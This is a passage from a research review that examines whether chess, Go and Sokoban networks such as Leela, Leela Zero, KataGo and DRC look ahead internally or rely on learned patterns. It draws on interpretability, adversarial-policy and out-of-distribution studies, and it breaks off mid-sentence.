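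Most of the list describes pieces and the squares they can reach in one or two moves. The mate-threat feature is already active in layer 1, so the network has had few earlier steps in which to work out the threat. Three chess players rated the complexity of sampled features on a scale from 1 to 5, and their scores averaged 2.25 for transcoder features and 2.54 for Lorsa features. Monroe and colleagues found similar features in Maia-3. Many of these correspond to forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved.

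The listed features are what we would expect if BT4 relied on a large store of tactical patterns. But a search would need many of the same features, because it also has to represent where pieces can move and which squares they attack. The list is also a small and biased sample. BT4's replacement layers contain about 490,000 features, and Lin and colleagues could check only those that fit a rule they could write down. This favors features that describe geometry over one or two moves, because the outcome of a five-move line is hard to put into a rule.

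The value features are more relevant to comparison, because a network that compares lines needs some evaluation of where each one leads. Two of the 21 features track value, one high and one low, and both respond across the whole board to BT4's rating of the current position. None of the 21 tracks the value of a position further along a particular line.

A harder case in the appendix looks more like search. BT4 gives a 42.7% probability to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage, which a player rated above 2100 might miss. The pathway for this move includes features related to a later queen check on f7 and to a plausible reply by Black's queen. This is evidence that the network has information about later moves, but again only for one candidate move.

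### "Parallel reasoning"

Lin and colleagues describe BT4 as reasoning in parallel about its candidate moves, which is fair in that the moves' pathways share few features and barely affect each other. But the design of the policy output would produce much of this separation anyway. BT4, like T82, scores each move from its source and target squares alone, so moves between different pairs of squares must have separate pathways at the end, whether the network searches or recalls patterns.

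Lin and colleagues' other measurements fit this explanation. Across 1,000 positions, they calculated how much of the features' influence on the chosen move came from that move's start and end squares. This share rose through the layers and was close to 100% by layer 14. The overlap between pathways was also highest when both moves started from the same square. The researchers themselves point out that the results agree with the design of the policy output.

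Testing networks with a different output could show how much the design matters. Monroe and colleagues mention two chess networks that do not score moves from pairs of squares. Maia-2 uses an ordinary feed-forward layer, and Allie predicts one of 1,968 move tokens, as a language model predicts words. If the pathways of rival moves also stayed separate in these networks, the separation would be better evidence of how networks choose moves.

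The word "reasoning" is harder to justify. Low overlap is equally compatible with one general procedure running on two lines at once and with two unrelated patterns that each support one move. Lin and colleagues label each active feature by its square. If they also count features by square, a single feature working on both lines would count as two, so a shared procedure could still show low overlap. If coupling really is as low as 1.8%, the lines hardly interact before the final scores, which is evidence against a comparison inside the network.

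The softmax compares the scores, and a search program also finishes by choosing the best of its candidates. If each score reflected where its line leads, this final step could be enough to count as search. The question would then be how the network computes each score, which neither the overlap nor the coupling can show.

### Comparisons within a line

The softmax can compare only the moves available now. A search has to make further comparisons inside each line, because the value of a first move $m$ depends on the opponent's best reply $r$ and the player's best follow-up $f$:

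$$v(m) = \min_r \max_f v(m, r, f).$$

These comparisons would have to take place before the final scores, so softmax competition could not imitate them.

Suppose the player has two ways to mate after the same first move and reply. Only one is needed, so if a network takes the best follow-up, its preference for the first move should fall only a little when a researcher patches one of the two mating squares, and much more when both are patched. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR gate. If the network instead adds up the support from each mate, patching either square should weaken its preference for the first move.

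Cruz found ten puzzles of this kind and reports that both mates reinforce the first move, which slightly favors the idea that the network adds up support from the two lines. But this observation comes from the attention of head L12H12, which contributed little in these puzzles, and Cruz did not compare patching one square with patching both.

Positions where the opponent has several plausible replies would provide an even better test. If a first move works against one reply but fails against another, a network that searches should score the move by the reply that refutes it. The existing puzzle sets are poorly suited to this test because Jenner and colleagues and Cruz mostly selected puzzles in which the opponent has one obvious reply.

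## Testing on long forced lines: ladders in Go, with Sokoban for comparison

The evidence of look-ahead in T82 fades at about the seventh move. Go has forced lines several times as long, some so regular that beginners can judge them at a glance.

### A chase across the board

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. The stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Go players call these points the group's liberties.

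In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with only one liberty. The defender plays there, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker takes one away. This repeats as the group zigzags diagonally across the board, until it reaches the edge and the defender loses the whole group. But if one of the defender's stones stands in the path, the group connects to it and escapes. This stone is called a ladder breaker, and an attacker who starts a ladder that has one is usually making a serious mistake.

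The chase takes four moves to advance one point along the diagonal. A ladder across the whole board can take about 60 moves, according to xela in *How LZ reads out ladders*, a series of tests on a Go forum. Since every move is forced and the staircase keeps the same shape, a player can look along the diagonal for a stone in the way instead of working through each move.

Ladders have been surprisingly hard for Go programs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, which beat top professionals, often mishandled them. AlphaGo and KataGo avoided the problem by using separate code to work out ladders and pass the results to the network.

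### One channel in Leela Zero

Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, investigated how a network judges ladders without this help. Du examined only the network of Leela Zero, a Go program separate from the chess program Leela, and left out its search program. The network receives only the stones on the board over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. As with the chess network, its policy output is trained to predict the results of a tree search.

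The network is convolutional and has 40 blocks, which Du also calls layers and numbers from 0. After each block it has 256 channels, each a 19×19 map with one number for every point on the board.

Du built 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair contained the start of the same ladder, with the attacker to move, but only one had a breaker, a single stone in the ladder's path. The ladder's starting point and the breaker's position varied between pairs. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

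To find the parts responsible, Du ran the network on the board without a breaker and patched in activations from the board with one. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the ladder move's probability, the effect of a patch is

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}}-\ell_{\text{no breaker}}}.$$

An effect of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means the network treated the open path exactly as if it had a breaker.

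Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%. Based on the average figures, this lowers the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The patch changes 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers in the 40 blocks. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of only 15.7% in the same layers. Ladders can run in four directions. Du studied only one, but Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project, found a similar early channel for each of the other three.

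Channel 118 detects breakers but not ladders. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones to remove the ladder, the policy output changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. The network apparently checks the diagonal whether or not there is a ladder, and later layers combine the result with information about the ladder itself.

Du also found a few channels that, when plotted on the board, seemed to show the ladder being played out. Internal search might look like this, but the channels did not affect the network's choice. Du concluded that Leela Zero seems to judge ladders with simple heuristics rather than search.

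Much of the mechanism remains unexplained. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form the signal in channel 118, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the difference between the boards, less than half the effect of the channel itself. It is also unclear how the network detects that a ladder has begun, and what the later layers do with the early signal. When Du read out the network's preferred moves after each layer, they did not closely resemble the final output until after layer 30. Du's boards also had only single-stone breakers, although a breaker can depend on a complicated fight elsewhere on the board.

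### How far information can travel

In a convolutional network, information spreads across the board at a limited speed. A 3×3 convolution computes each point's new numbers from that point and its eight neighbours, so information can move one point in any direction, including diagonally. Leela Zero applies one convolution to the input and two more in each block. After $n$ blocks, information can therefore have travelled at most

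$$d(n)=2n+1$$

points. This is 11 points after five blocks and 81 after all 40. The most distant points on the board are 18 apart, so nine blocks are enough for any stone to affect any point.

In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker takes at least four blocks to reach the start of the ladder. At four moves per diagonal point, the breaker is roughly 30 moves ahead. Channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards by layer 4, after 11 convolutions. If each convolution worked out one move, the network could have followed the chase for at most 11 moves by then. Reaching the breaker requires covering about three moves per convolution, which a signal that just passes along the diagonal can easily do.

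The patching result alone is weaker evidence about timing than it looks. Du replaced channel 118 at every point on the board, including those around the breaker, so some of the effect may come from information that had not yet reached the start of the ladder.

More blocks allow information to travel further, but a network also has to learn what to do with it. xela tested seven Leela Zero networks from different stages of the project on two similar positions. The ladder works in one of them and fails in the other. These are the probabilities that each network's policy output gave to starting the ladder, before any search:

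| Network | Blocks | Ladder works | Ladder fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

Only the 40-block network distinguished the two positions. The breaker is 12 points from the start of the ladder, just too far for the convolutions of a 5-block network to reach. The networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks could easily have connected the two points, but they favoured the ladder about equally in both positions, so distance does not explain their failure. The 40-block network also came later in the project, so the improvement may be due to further training rather than extra blocks.

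Even with 2,000 rounds of external search, these three networks chose the failing ladder and spent more than 90% of the rounds on it. Some of the 5- and 6-block networks, which were less certain about which moves to ignore, read the ladder to the end and rejected it.

This is only one pair of positions, and the two differ in more than the breaker. Another forum member suggested moving the breaker one point at a time, to check that the 40-block network had not simply learned to avoid such ladders whenever the defender has a stone in the far corner. Du's 50 pairs partly address this concern, because the breaker's position varied and the 40-block network still responded to it.

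### Neither search nor a recalled line

Du's results suggest that Leela Zero mainly checks the diagonal. If so, it has learned a shortcut, using a property of the present board to predict how a long line will end. This method would fit neither side of the dispute over chess networks. It isn't search, because the network doesn't generate the positions along the ladder, and it doesn't require the network to have stored a 60-move sequence or a separate answer for each possible location of a breaker.

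A shortcut can look like deep look-ahead. A network using one can choose correctly between two moves whose consequences are 30 moves away, and its choice can depend on information about a distant point that matters only late in the line. Patching that information would change the choice, just as patching h4 did in the knight sacrifice. The length of a line is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has computed.

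Chess has shortcuts too. When a pawn is running to promote and only the enemy king can stop it, players use the "rule of the square". They imagine a square with one side running from the pawn to the promotion rank, and if the king can step inside that square, it catches the pawn. For a pawn five steps from promotion, players can predict the result of a nine-move race without working out any of the moves. T82's attention heads can compare distant squares directly, so it could learn such a rule. Jenner and colleagues filtered out puzzles that a weak network could solve, but this excludes only the shortcuts that the weak network had also learned.

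Even a fairly general shortcut can fail where a real search would not. For example, a player who only looks for a stone on the diagonal can miss a ladder breaker that depends on a nearby fight, but would notice it by playing the ladder out in full. Boards with complicated breakers would therefore be a good test of whether Leela Zero searches or uses a shortcut, especially if the ladders were short enough for a search to follow.

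There are already signs that Leela Zero's method is narrower than a simple scan. Du used only two starting lengths for the ladders because the network judged longer and shorter ones much less accurately. A ladder that has already run for several steps has less distance left to cover, so it should be no harder to scan and should be easier to play out. Du attributes the errors on long ladders to their rarity in training, since players almost never continue ladders in real games. If the network recalls patterns, we would expect its accuracy to depend on how common a position was in training. It may have learned to scan the diagonal but to use the result only when the ladder resembles those in its training games.

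In a newer study, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the type of network matters. They trained two 10-block networks on a million games by strong human players, one fully convolutional and the other with transformer blocks in three of the ten places. They then froze both networks and trained a small additional output on each to predict whether the defender of a ladder would escape. On 166,500 test positions, the convolutional network reached 59.2% and the mixed network 80.0%.

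Ju and colleagues counted every uncertain prediction as wrong, so 50% is not quite the right baseline, even though escapes and captures were equally common in the data. Ten blocks of convolutions can carry information across the whole board, so the convolutional network's poor result is another case where distance was not the obstacle. Attention presumably makes a diagonal easier to check. The experiment shows that the mixed network holds more information about ladders, but not how the network computes this information or whether it uses the information to choose moves.

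### Groups that form a ring

Ladders are long lines with a simple shape, whereas KataGo's best-known weakness involves an unusual shape that people can judge with little calculation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this weakness by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

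The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo with a trick that *Adversarial policies in Go* illustrates with example games. It builds a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often predicts the loss only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

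The table shows how often adversaries beat different versions of KataGo, along with a transformer that researchers trained in a similar way.

| Opponent | Search rounds per move | Adversary's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
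| KataGo, December 2023, with more retraining | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even when the network used only 32 rounds of search. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 rounds of search.

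Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried a stronger defence, training KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat the earlier adversaries but still lost 42% of its games against the latest one. Most of the successful attacks used rings that differed in size, in position or in the stones inside. These differences matter little to a human player, but what KataGo had learned about one ring did not reliably carry over to the next.

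### Why KataGo misjudges a ring

In 2023 David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post about the attack. A convolutional network can count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to neighbouring stone. This works when the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can travel around and the network can count the same liberties two or three times, so the group seems much safer than it is. In Wu's tests, the error disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded.

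The transformer in the last row of the table tested this idea. A transformer doesn't need to pass totals from one stone to the next, so it should have handled rings much better if convolutions were the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained one to a professional level, but it lost 78% of its games to an adapted adversary and misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutions are not the cause. They suspect self-play, in which a network plays only opponents with the same blind spots.

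In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu puts more weight on the training data. There are an enormous number of kinds of fights between large groups. Self-play covers the ordinary ones fairly well, but it rarely produces rings, and the network doesn't generalize well enough from ordinary fights to those with rings. An adversary only needs to find one kind of fight that the network gets wrong.

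Ju and colleagues had better results with their mixed network, which lost 23.9% of games to the original adversary, compared with 70.4% for the convolutional network. However, they did not retrain the adversary against it, and retrained adversaries defeated the other defences. The KataGo project switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026, but Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that the switch alone will remove the weakness.

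### What the failures say about search

Only the first row of the table describes a network choosing moves in a single pass. The other rows describe a full program that certainly searches, yet it lost most of its games even at ten million rounds per move. So a system can search and still make this mistake. The search relies on the network's evaluations, so if the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search makes the same error. A network that searched internally with the same faulty evaluation would presumably make it too.

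The ring is therefore better evidence about how KataGo evaluates groups than about whether it looks ahead. If KataGo had a method of counting liberties that worked for any shape, retraining it on a few rings should have fixed the rest. It seems instead to use approximations that are reliable for common shapes. Wu made a similar point about Leela Zero in a comment on Du's post, describing its judgement of large groups as heuristics built on other heuristics.

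Tseng and colleagues found another weakness that bears more directly on look-ahead. Go's superko rule forbids a player from recreating an earlier whole-board position. Their "gift" adversary sets up a situation in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 rounds of search. KataGo had trained under the rule, and its input marks the moves that superko currently forbids.

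The mistake takes only two or three moves, and Wu calls it a blind spot in both the policy and value outputs. He noted that the same shape often appears in ordinary games, where superko is irrelevant and the gift is harmless. When he switched the rule on and off in these positions, the network's predictions did not change. This is close to p.b.'s example of the bishop that blocks the rook's mate. The network has information about the rule and recognizes the shape, but does not connect them when the combination is rare. Calculating those two or three moves correctly would have shown that the recapture was illegal.

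More external search also corrects the gift mistake more easily than the ring mistake, as we would expect if the network recognises a familiar shape and the search program then works out the exception. But this is only one tactic, and an internal search might have learned an incomplete version of the rules.

### Planning in Sokoban

DRC, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, is a clearer example of a network that does work things out. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez and colleagues designed DRC to learn the game by trial and error, without a search program or a built-in model of the rules. DRC is recurrent, which means it runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations over from one run to the next.

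In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find plans in DRC's activations and trace how they formed. They then confirmed that altering the plans changed the network's behaviour. Jenner's team could not do the equivalent in T82. DRC's planning closely resembles a search that works forward from the current position and backward from the goal, along several paths at once. Sandmann and colleagues note that Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) also identified planning circuits that affect a Sokoban network's moves.

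DRC also solves more levels if researchers let it run for more steps before it has to act. Bush and colleagues found that this ability appeared during training at the same time as the plans. Extra steps could help in other ways, for instance by giving the network longer to recognise a difficult pattern, but the improvement and the altered plans together are good evidence of a depth-extendable procedure. Researchers can't give T82 or BT4 the same test, because neither network can run for longer. If a recurrent chess network passed it, researchers would still have to show that the network's plans allow for an opponent, which Sokoban doesn't have.

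## Testing on unfamiliar positions

Researchers can test Leela's network on positions unlike those in its training games, though they can't give it extra steps on a hard position as they did with DRC. A general procedure for working out lines should also work on unfamiliar positions, while stored patterns should help only where they still fit.

Unfamiliar positions are usually also harder, so a network may fail on them because they are unfamiliar or because they are hard. Researchers have tested networks on problems composed to be difficult, boards with more pieces than a game starts with, and games from shuffled starting positions.

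### Composed chess problems

In September 2024, p.b. tested Leela's network on composed problems, which are puzzles that people invent rather than take from games. Composers usually want the solution to be hard to guess. p.b. also expected the positions to differ somewhat from those in Leela's training, which would make any failure to generalise easier to see.

p.b. downloaded 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. Many of them used made-up rules. After removing those and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 problems in which White moves first and wins. White is often so far ahead in such problems that the only difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training does not reward. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten.

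p.b. counted a problem as solved if the network's top choice was the right first move. By this standard it solved slightly more than half. Picking a legal move at random would solve only a few percent, so the network clearly has some way of finding these moves. p.b. then looked for signs of how it did so.

### Longer mates, solved more often

Longer mates are generally harder for people and for search programs, but on the composed problems the network solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. p.b. took this as evidence that the network was guessing first moves from patterns. The composer of a short mate has few moves to show something clever, so the first move is probably the surprising one, while a longer mate can begin more naturally.

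Ordinary puzzles show the opposite trend. In the tests by Miłosz and colleagues, BT4's accuracy fell from 99.9% on mates in one to 58.0% on mates in five. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the network preserved the forced mate at every turn, so the longer puzzles gave it more chances to fail. But the first move also seems to get harder. Once the player has made the right first move and the opponent has replied, a mate in $n$ is usually a mate in $n-1$. If the resulting positions are about as hard as other mates of that length, accuracy on the first move alone is roughly

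$$a_n \approx \frac{S_n}{S_{n-1}},$$

where $S_n$ is the share of mates in $n$ that the network solves completely. This gives 99% for mates in two, 94% in three, 83% in four and 75% in five.

The reversed trend therefore probably comes from the way people compose problems, as p.b. suggested, which makes it weaker evidence against look-ahead than p.b. thought. A full-width search would find a mate in two however odd the first move looked, but T82's 15 layers are too few for one. A selective search follows only moves that already look promising, so it too would miss a short mate that starts with a strange move and find a longer one that starts with a natural move.

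### Won positions at 40%

p.b.'s other test compared the policy and value outputs, since a network that had followed the line to mate should also have rated the position as winning. On the mates it solved, the average winning chance was only about 40%. On those it missed, the average was about 30%. Neither figure changed with the length of the mate, although every position was a forced win.

p.b. also compared the full distributions and found no big difference between solved and unsolved problems. The average of 40% alone would not have ruled out a group of problems that the network rated as completely won. A person or a search program usually becomes much more confident after finding a mate, but the network showed no such jump.

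The network's estimates of White's winning chances depended strongly on material. When White was too far behind, the average estimate fell to zero, even on problems where the network had picked the winning move. Someone who had seen the mate would have ignored the missing pieces. p.b. concluded that the network recognises several tactical motifs that might combine into a successful attack, but does not work out the winning combination.

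The averages put a rough limit on how often the network could have worked out the mate. Suppose it did so for a share $f$ of the mates it solved and rated those as certain wins, while rating the rest like the ones it missed. Then

$$0.4 = f\times 1 + (1-f)\times 0.3,$$

and $f$ is 1/7, or about 14%. If it rated the mates it had worked out at only 80%, the share would be 20%. Both figures assume that a line the network has worked out also reaches its value output. That may not always happen, since the two outputs can disagree even on puzzles where T82 has the right move in an intermediate layer.

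p.b. did not claim to have excluded look-ahead altogether. The results also fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and occasionally solves a problem by looking ahead. But p.b. did think they ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill at solving puzzles or predicting results.

### Jenner's reply

Jenner suspected that the problems were too hard. The network may often pick the right first move "by luck", because the move looks natural for other reasons, without detecting why it works. Its estimate of White's chances would then stay low on these problems, even if it looks ahead in easier ones.

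Jenner and colleagues had used the weak network Little Demon 2 to filter out such cases. Jenner made several predictions about p.b.'s problems:

- The interventions from the original study would have smaller effects on them.
- Little Demon 2 would give the right first moves a fair amount of probability.
- Leela's network would be much less confident than on the filtered puzzles.
- It would often get later moves wrong, even after a correct first move.

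Jenner admitted that the prediction about confidence was easy to meet, because the filter had kept only puzzles where T82 gave the right move a probability of at least 50%. The prediction about later moves would be more useful to test. A network that plays the first move of a combination and then misses the next one probably didn't base its first move on where the line leads.

Jenner's explanation seems plausible, but if luck explains many of the right first moves, the network can solve a large share of some very difficult problems without look-ahead. A correct move in a hard position is then weak evidence that a network has calculated anything, unless a filter has removed the moves that look natural.

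p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network and decided against it. Critics could say that p.b. had picked out the problems transformers are bad at and then shown that a bigger transformer was bad at them too. This is a reasonable worry if the test measures accuracy. It matters less for a comparison of the policy and value outputs, which can use only puzzles that the strong network gets right.

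For this comparison, a researcher could run T82 once on each of the 22,500 filtered puzzles from the original study and look at the winning chance it estimates for the player in positions where the player is level or behind in material. High estimates would suggest that the value output reflects the tactic, though a stored pattern could also produce them. Moderate estimates would extend p.b.'s result to puzzles that Jenner considers fair.

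By the end of the exchange, Jenner and p.b. were close to agreeing about Leela. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and objected mainly to using such specific problems to rule out a larger part. p.b. said they didn't disagree much, because Jenner's claims were so careful. They still differed over what counts as search, but Jenner no longer knew of an experiment for which they would clearly predict different results.

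### Help mates

p.b. suggested one more experiment, which was to fine-tune Leela's network on help mates. In these problems the two sides cooperate to mate one of the kings. Many patterns from ordinary games would be useless, because they depend on an opponent who tries to avoid mate. A network with a procedure for following lines could reuse it, and should therefore learn the new task much more easily.

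In a help mate the opponent picks the reply that helps most, so in the earlier formula for the value of a first move, the minimum over replies becomes a maximum:

$$v(m) = \max_r \max_f v(m, r, f).$$

p.b. expected the result to be difficult to interpret, and Jenner's prediction shows why. Jenner thought that Leela's network would learn help mates faster than a network starting from scratch, but mostly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition than to search. Any strong chess network already has information about how the pieces move and which squares they attack. This would help with the new task whether or not the network can follow a line.

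Slow learning would be just as ambiguous, because a network that searches might assume a hostile opponent at every step, and fine-tuning would have to change each of those steps.

Varying the length of the problems might make the test more informative. One could fine-tune the network only on help mates in two and then test it on help mates in three. The pieces move the same way in both, so knowing how they move would not alone explain success on the longer problems. A network that had adapted a reusable step should do better on them than one that had learned a new set of short patterns.

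### Boards with extra pieces

p.b. thought that clear proof would require either much better interpretability methods or control over the training data. Mészáros and colleagues had control over the data, because they trained their own network. As mentioned earlier, it fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with extra pieces of one kind or two bishops on same-coloured squares, which they had kept out of its training, and 58.8% of ordinary ones.

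With 1,000 puzzles in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the real loss could be anything from almost nothing to about eight points. The unfamiliar puzzles also had shorter solutions, averaging 3.4 moves instead of 3.7, which may have hidden part of the loss.

This network plays much worse than Leela. It has 270 million parameters, more than twice as many as T82, but its rating in bullet games on Lichess was only 1550. Jenner and colleagues put a Leela network's rating on the site at over 2600. This network also learned from Stockfish's moves rather than from Leela's searches. Its results show how well one chess transformer generalises, and Leela could generalise better or worse.

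Mészáros and colleagues also compared single moves with Stockfish's choices in several kinds of position:

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
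| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Extreme boards with many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network handled extra pieces well in puzzles but poorly in other game positions, where its moves agreed less often with Stockfish's. The lower agreement is partly due to the number of good moves available. A puzzle has only one, but a player with three queens often has many, so the network can choose a winning move that Stockfish ranks lower.

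This problem is worst on the extreme boards, where White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone king. Almost any sensible move should win, so matching Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time means little by itself. But the network also rarely chose a move in Stockfish's top ten. By a rough count, a typical board has 60 legal moves, so random legal moves would do about as well. Boards with so many attacking pieces should often have a short forced mate, and a network that could work out lines from the rules alone should sometimes find one.

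A selective search might still fail on these boards if the network could no longer identify promising moves. The result therefore counts against a procedure that needs only the rules of chess, but not against one that depends on learned move prediction.

### Legal moves and calculation

The network still played legal moves on 90% of the extreme boards, so it must have learned something general about how the pieces move. That doesn't necessarily mean it can calculate, because a legal move can be found from the current position alone, while calculating requires applying the rules again to positions that would arise later.

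A pinned piece can't move if doing so would expose its own king to capture, so avoiding such moves could involve looking ahead to the opponent's reply. Mészáros and colleagues tested the network on 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, 342 of which had a pinned piece. It chose an illegal move in only four puzzles, all of them with a pinned piece. In one, it moved a pinned queen to a square from which it would have given mate if the move had been legal. It apparently recognised the mate but missed that the pin ruled out the move, much as we would expect if it relied on stored patterns. The 338 successes are not strong evidence of look-ahead, since a network can recognise a pin from the line between the king, the pinned piece and the attacker.

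The study's first version concluded that the network generalises compositionally, meaning that it combines familiar elements in new ways. The 2026 conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the network's grasp of the rules as robust but its strategic reasoning as "more limited". The later description fits the data better, especially the results from full games.

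### Chess960 and Horde

Chess960 shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces and otherwise keeps nearly the same rules as standard chess. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Mészáros and colleagues held a tournament in each variant between their network and five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games for each pair. For Horde, they used a related program that supports its rules.

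| Game | Network's place | Share of points | Rating compared with level-1 Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd of 6 | 61% | 214 points higher |
| Chess960 | 5th of 6 | 36% | 24 points lower |
| Horde | 6th of 6 | 15% | 289 points lower |

The network's rating relative to level-1 Stockfish was nearly 240 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. Full-strength Stockfish played the first 20 moves of each Chess960 game, ten for each side, so the network can't have lost those points by playing the first moves badly. The unfamiliar arrangement of the pieces evidently still hurt the network later in the game. Weakened Stockfish presumably suffered less, because it searches in the same way whatever the starting position.

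Horde is less useful for this question because it changes the aim of the game. Even a network that calculated perfectly would play badly if it kept searching for checkmate against a king that isn't on the board. The network still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, probably because capturing pieces is useful in both Horde and standard chess.

On Lichess, the same network had similar ratings in both forms of chess, 1550 in standard bullet and 1571 in Chess960. However, it played only 100 games of each, and it faced humans in 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the standard ones. Lichess also rates the two forms separately, so the similar ratings do not refute the tournament result. Ruoss and colleagues found that a small network with 9 million parameters had a Lichess rating of 2054 in standard blitz but only 1539 in Chess960 against bots.

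Part of the drop may come from a less accurate representation of the position, before any calculation begins. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, trained probes on Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network to detect six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. On Chess960 positions, their best method's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. For knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away, it fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

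Lomasov and colleagues concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes were trained only on standard positions, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the probes rather than the network. The concepts tested also concern long-term advantages, which a player can judge without calculating a sequence of moves.

### When a program that searches does worse

Programs that search also do worse in unfamiliar positions, so a drop there is weaker evidence of recalled patterns than it would otherwise be. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used Leela as a reference for testing language models. They gave the full program, with its external search, two seconds per position. The 1,500 positions came in equal numbers from well-known openings, from sequences of 20 random moves, and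 from placing pieces on random squares.

Each move's loss was how much it worsened the position according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn. Leela never attempted an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 3.91 to 53.73 across the three groups of positions, and was presumably lowest in the openings and highest with randomly placed pieces. So a program that certainly searches can still do many times worse in one group than in another.

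The program's evaluations may be less reliable in strange positions, which would mislead its search. The positions may also just be harder, since randomly placed pieces often attack one another and a careless move can lose a queen. Pleiss and colleagues warn that they could not fully separate novelty from difficulty, and tests using composed problems and Chess960 have the same limitation.

One proposed test uses rare positions that could still arise in a game, matched with familiar ones for material and number of legal moves. Testing a single-pass network would also require matching the length of the solution and checking that the policy output gives every move in it a reasonable probability. Otherwise the network might fail only because the right move was never among its candidates.

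As a baseline, one could then run the same network with a small amount of search from Leela's own search program, and compare how much performance drops on the unfamiliar positions with and without search. If the two drops were similar, the likely cause would be poor evaluations or harder positions. If performance dropped much more in a single pass without search, the search program would be supplying something that the network had not learned to do in general.

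## When the network finds the line but plays another move

Most tests on unfamiliar positions score a network by the move it plays. This can mislead, because a network might compute a winning line and still play another move if other parts of it give that move more weight. BT4's missed mate in one was a small example. The network had correct information about the mating square but ranked a pawn capture first.

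In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) noticed that T82 often favours the right move in a middle layer and then drops it. The November 2026 version of the study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argues that T82 finds these moves by looking ahead and that a learned preference for safe play then overrides them.

### Reading a move from each layer

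The study reads out a move after each layer with a method known as the logit lens. If $h$ stands for the lists of numbers on all 64 squares, each layer of T82 computes

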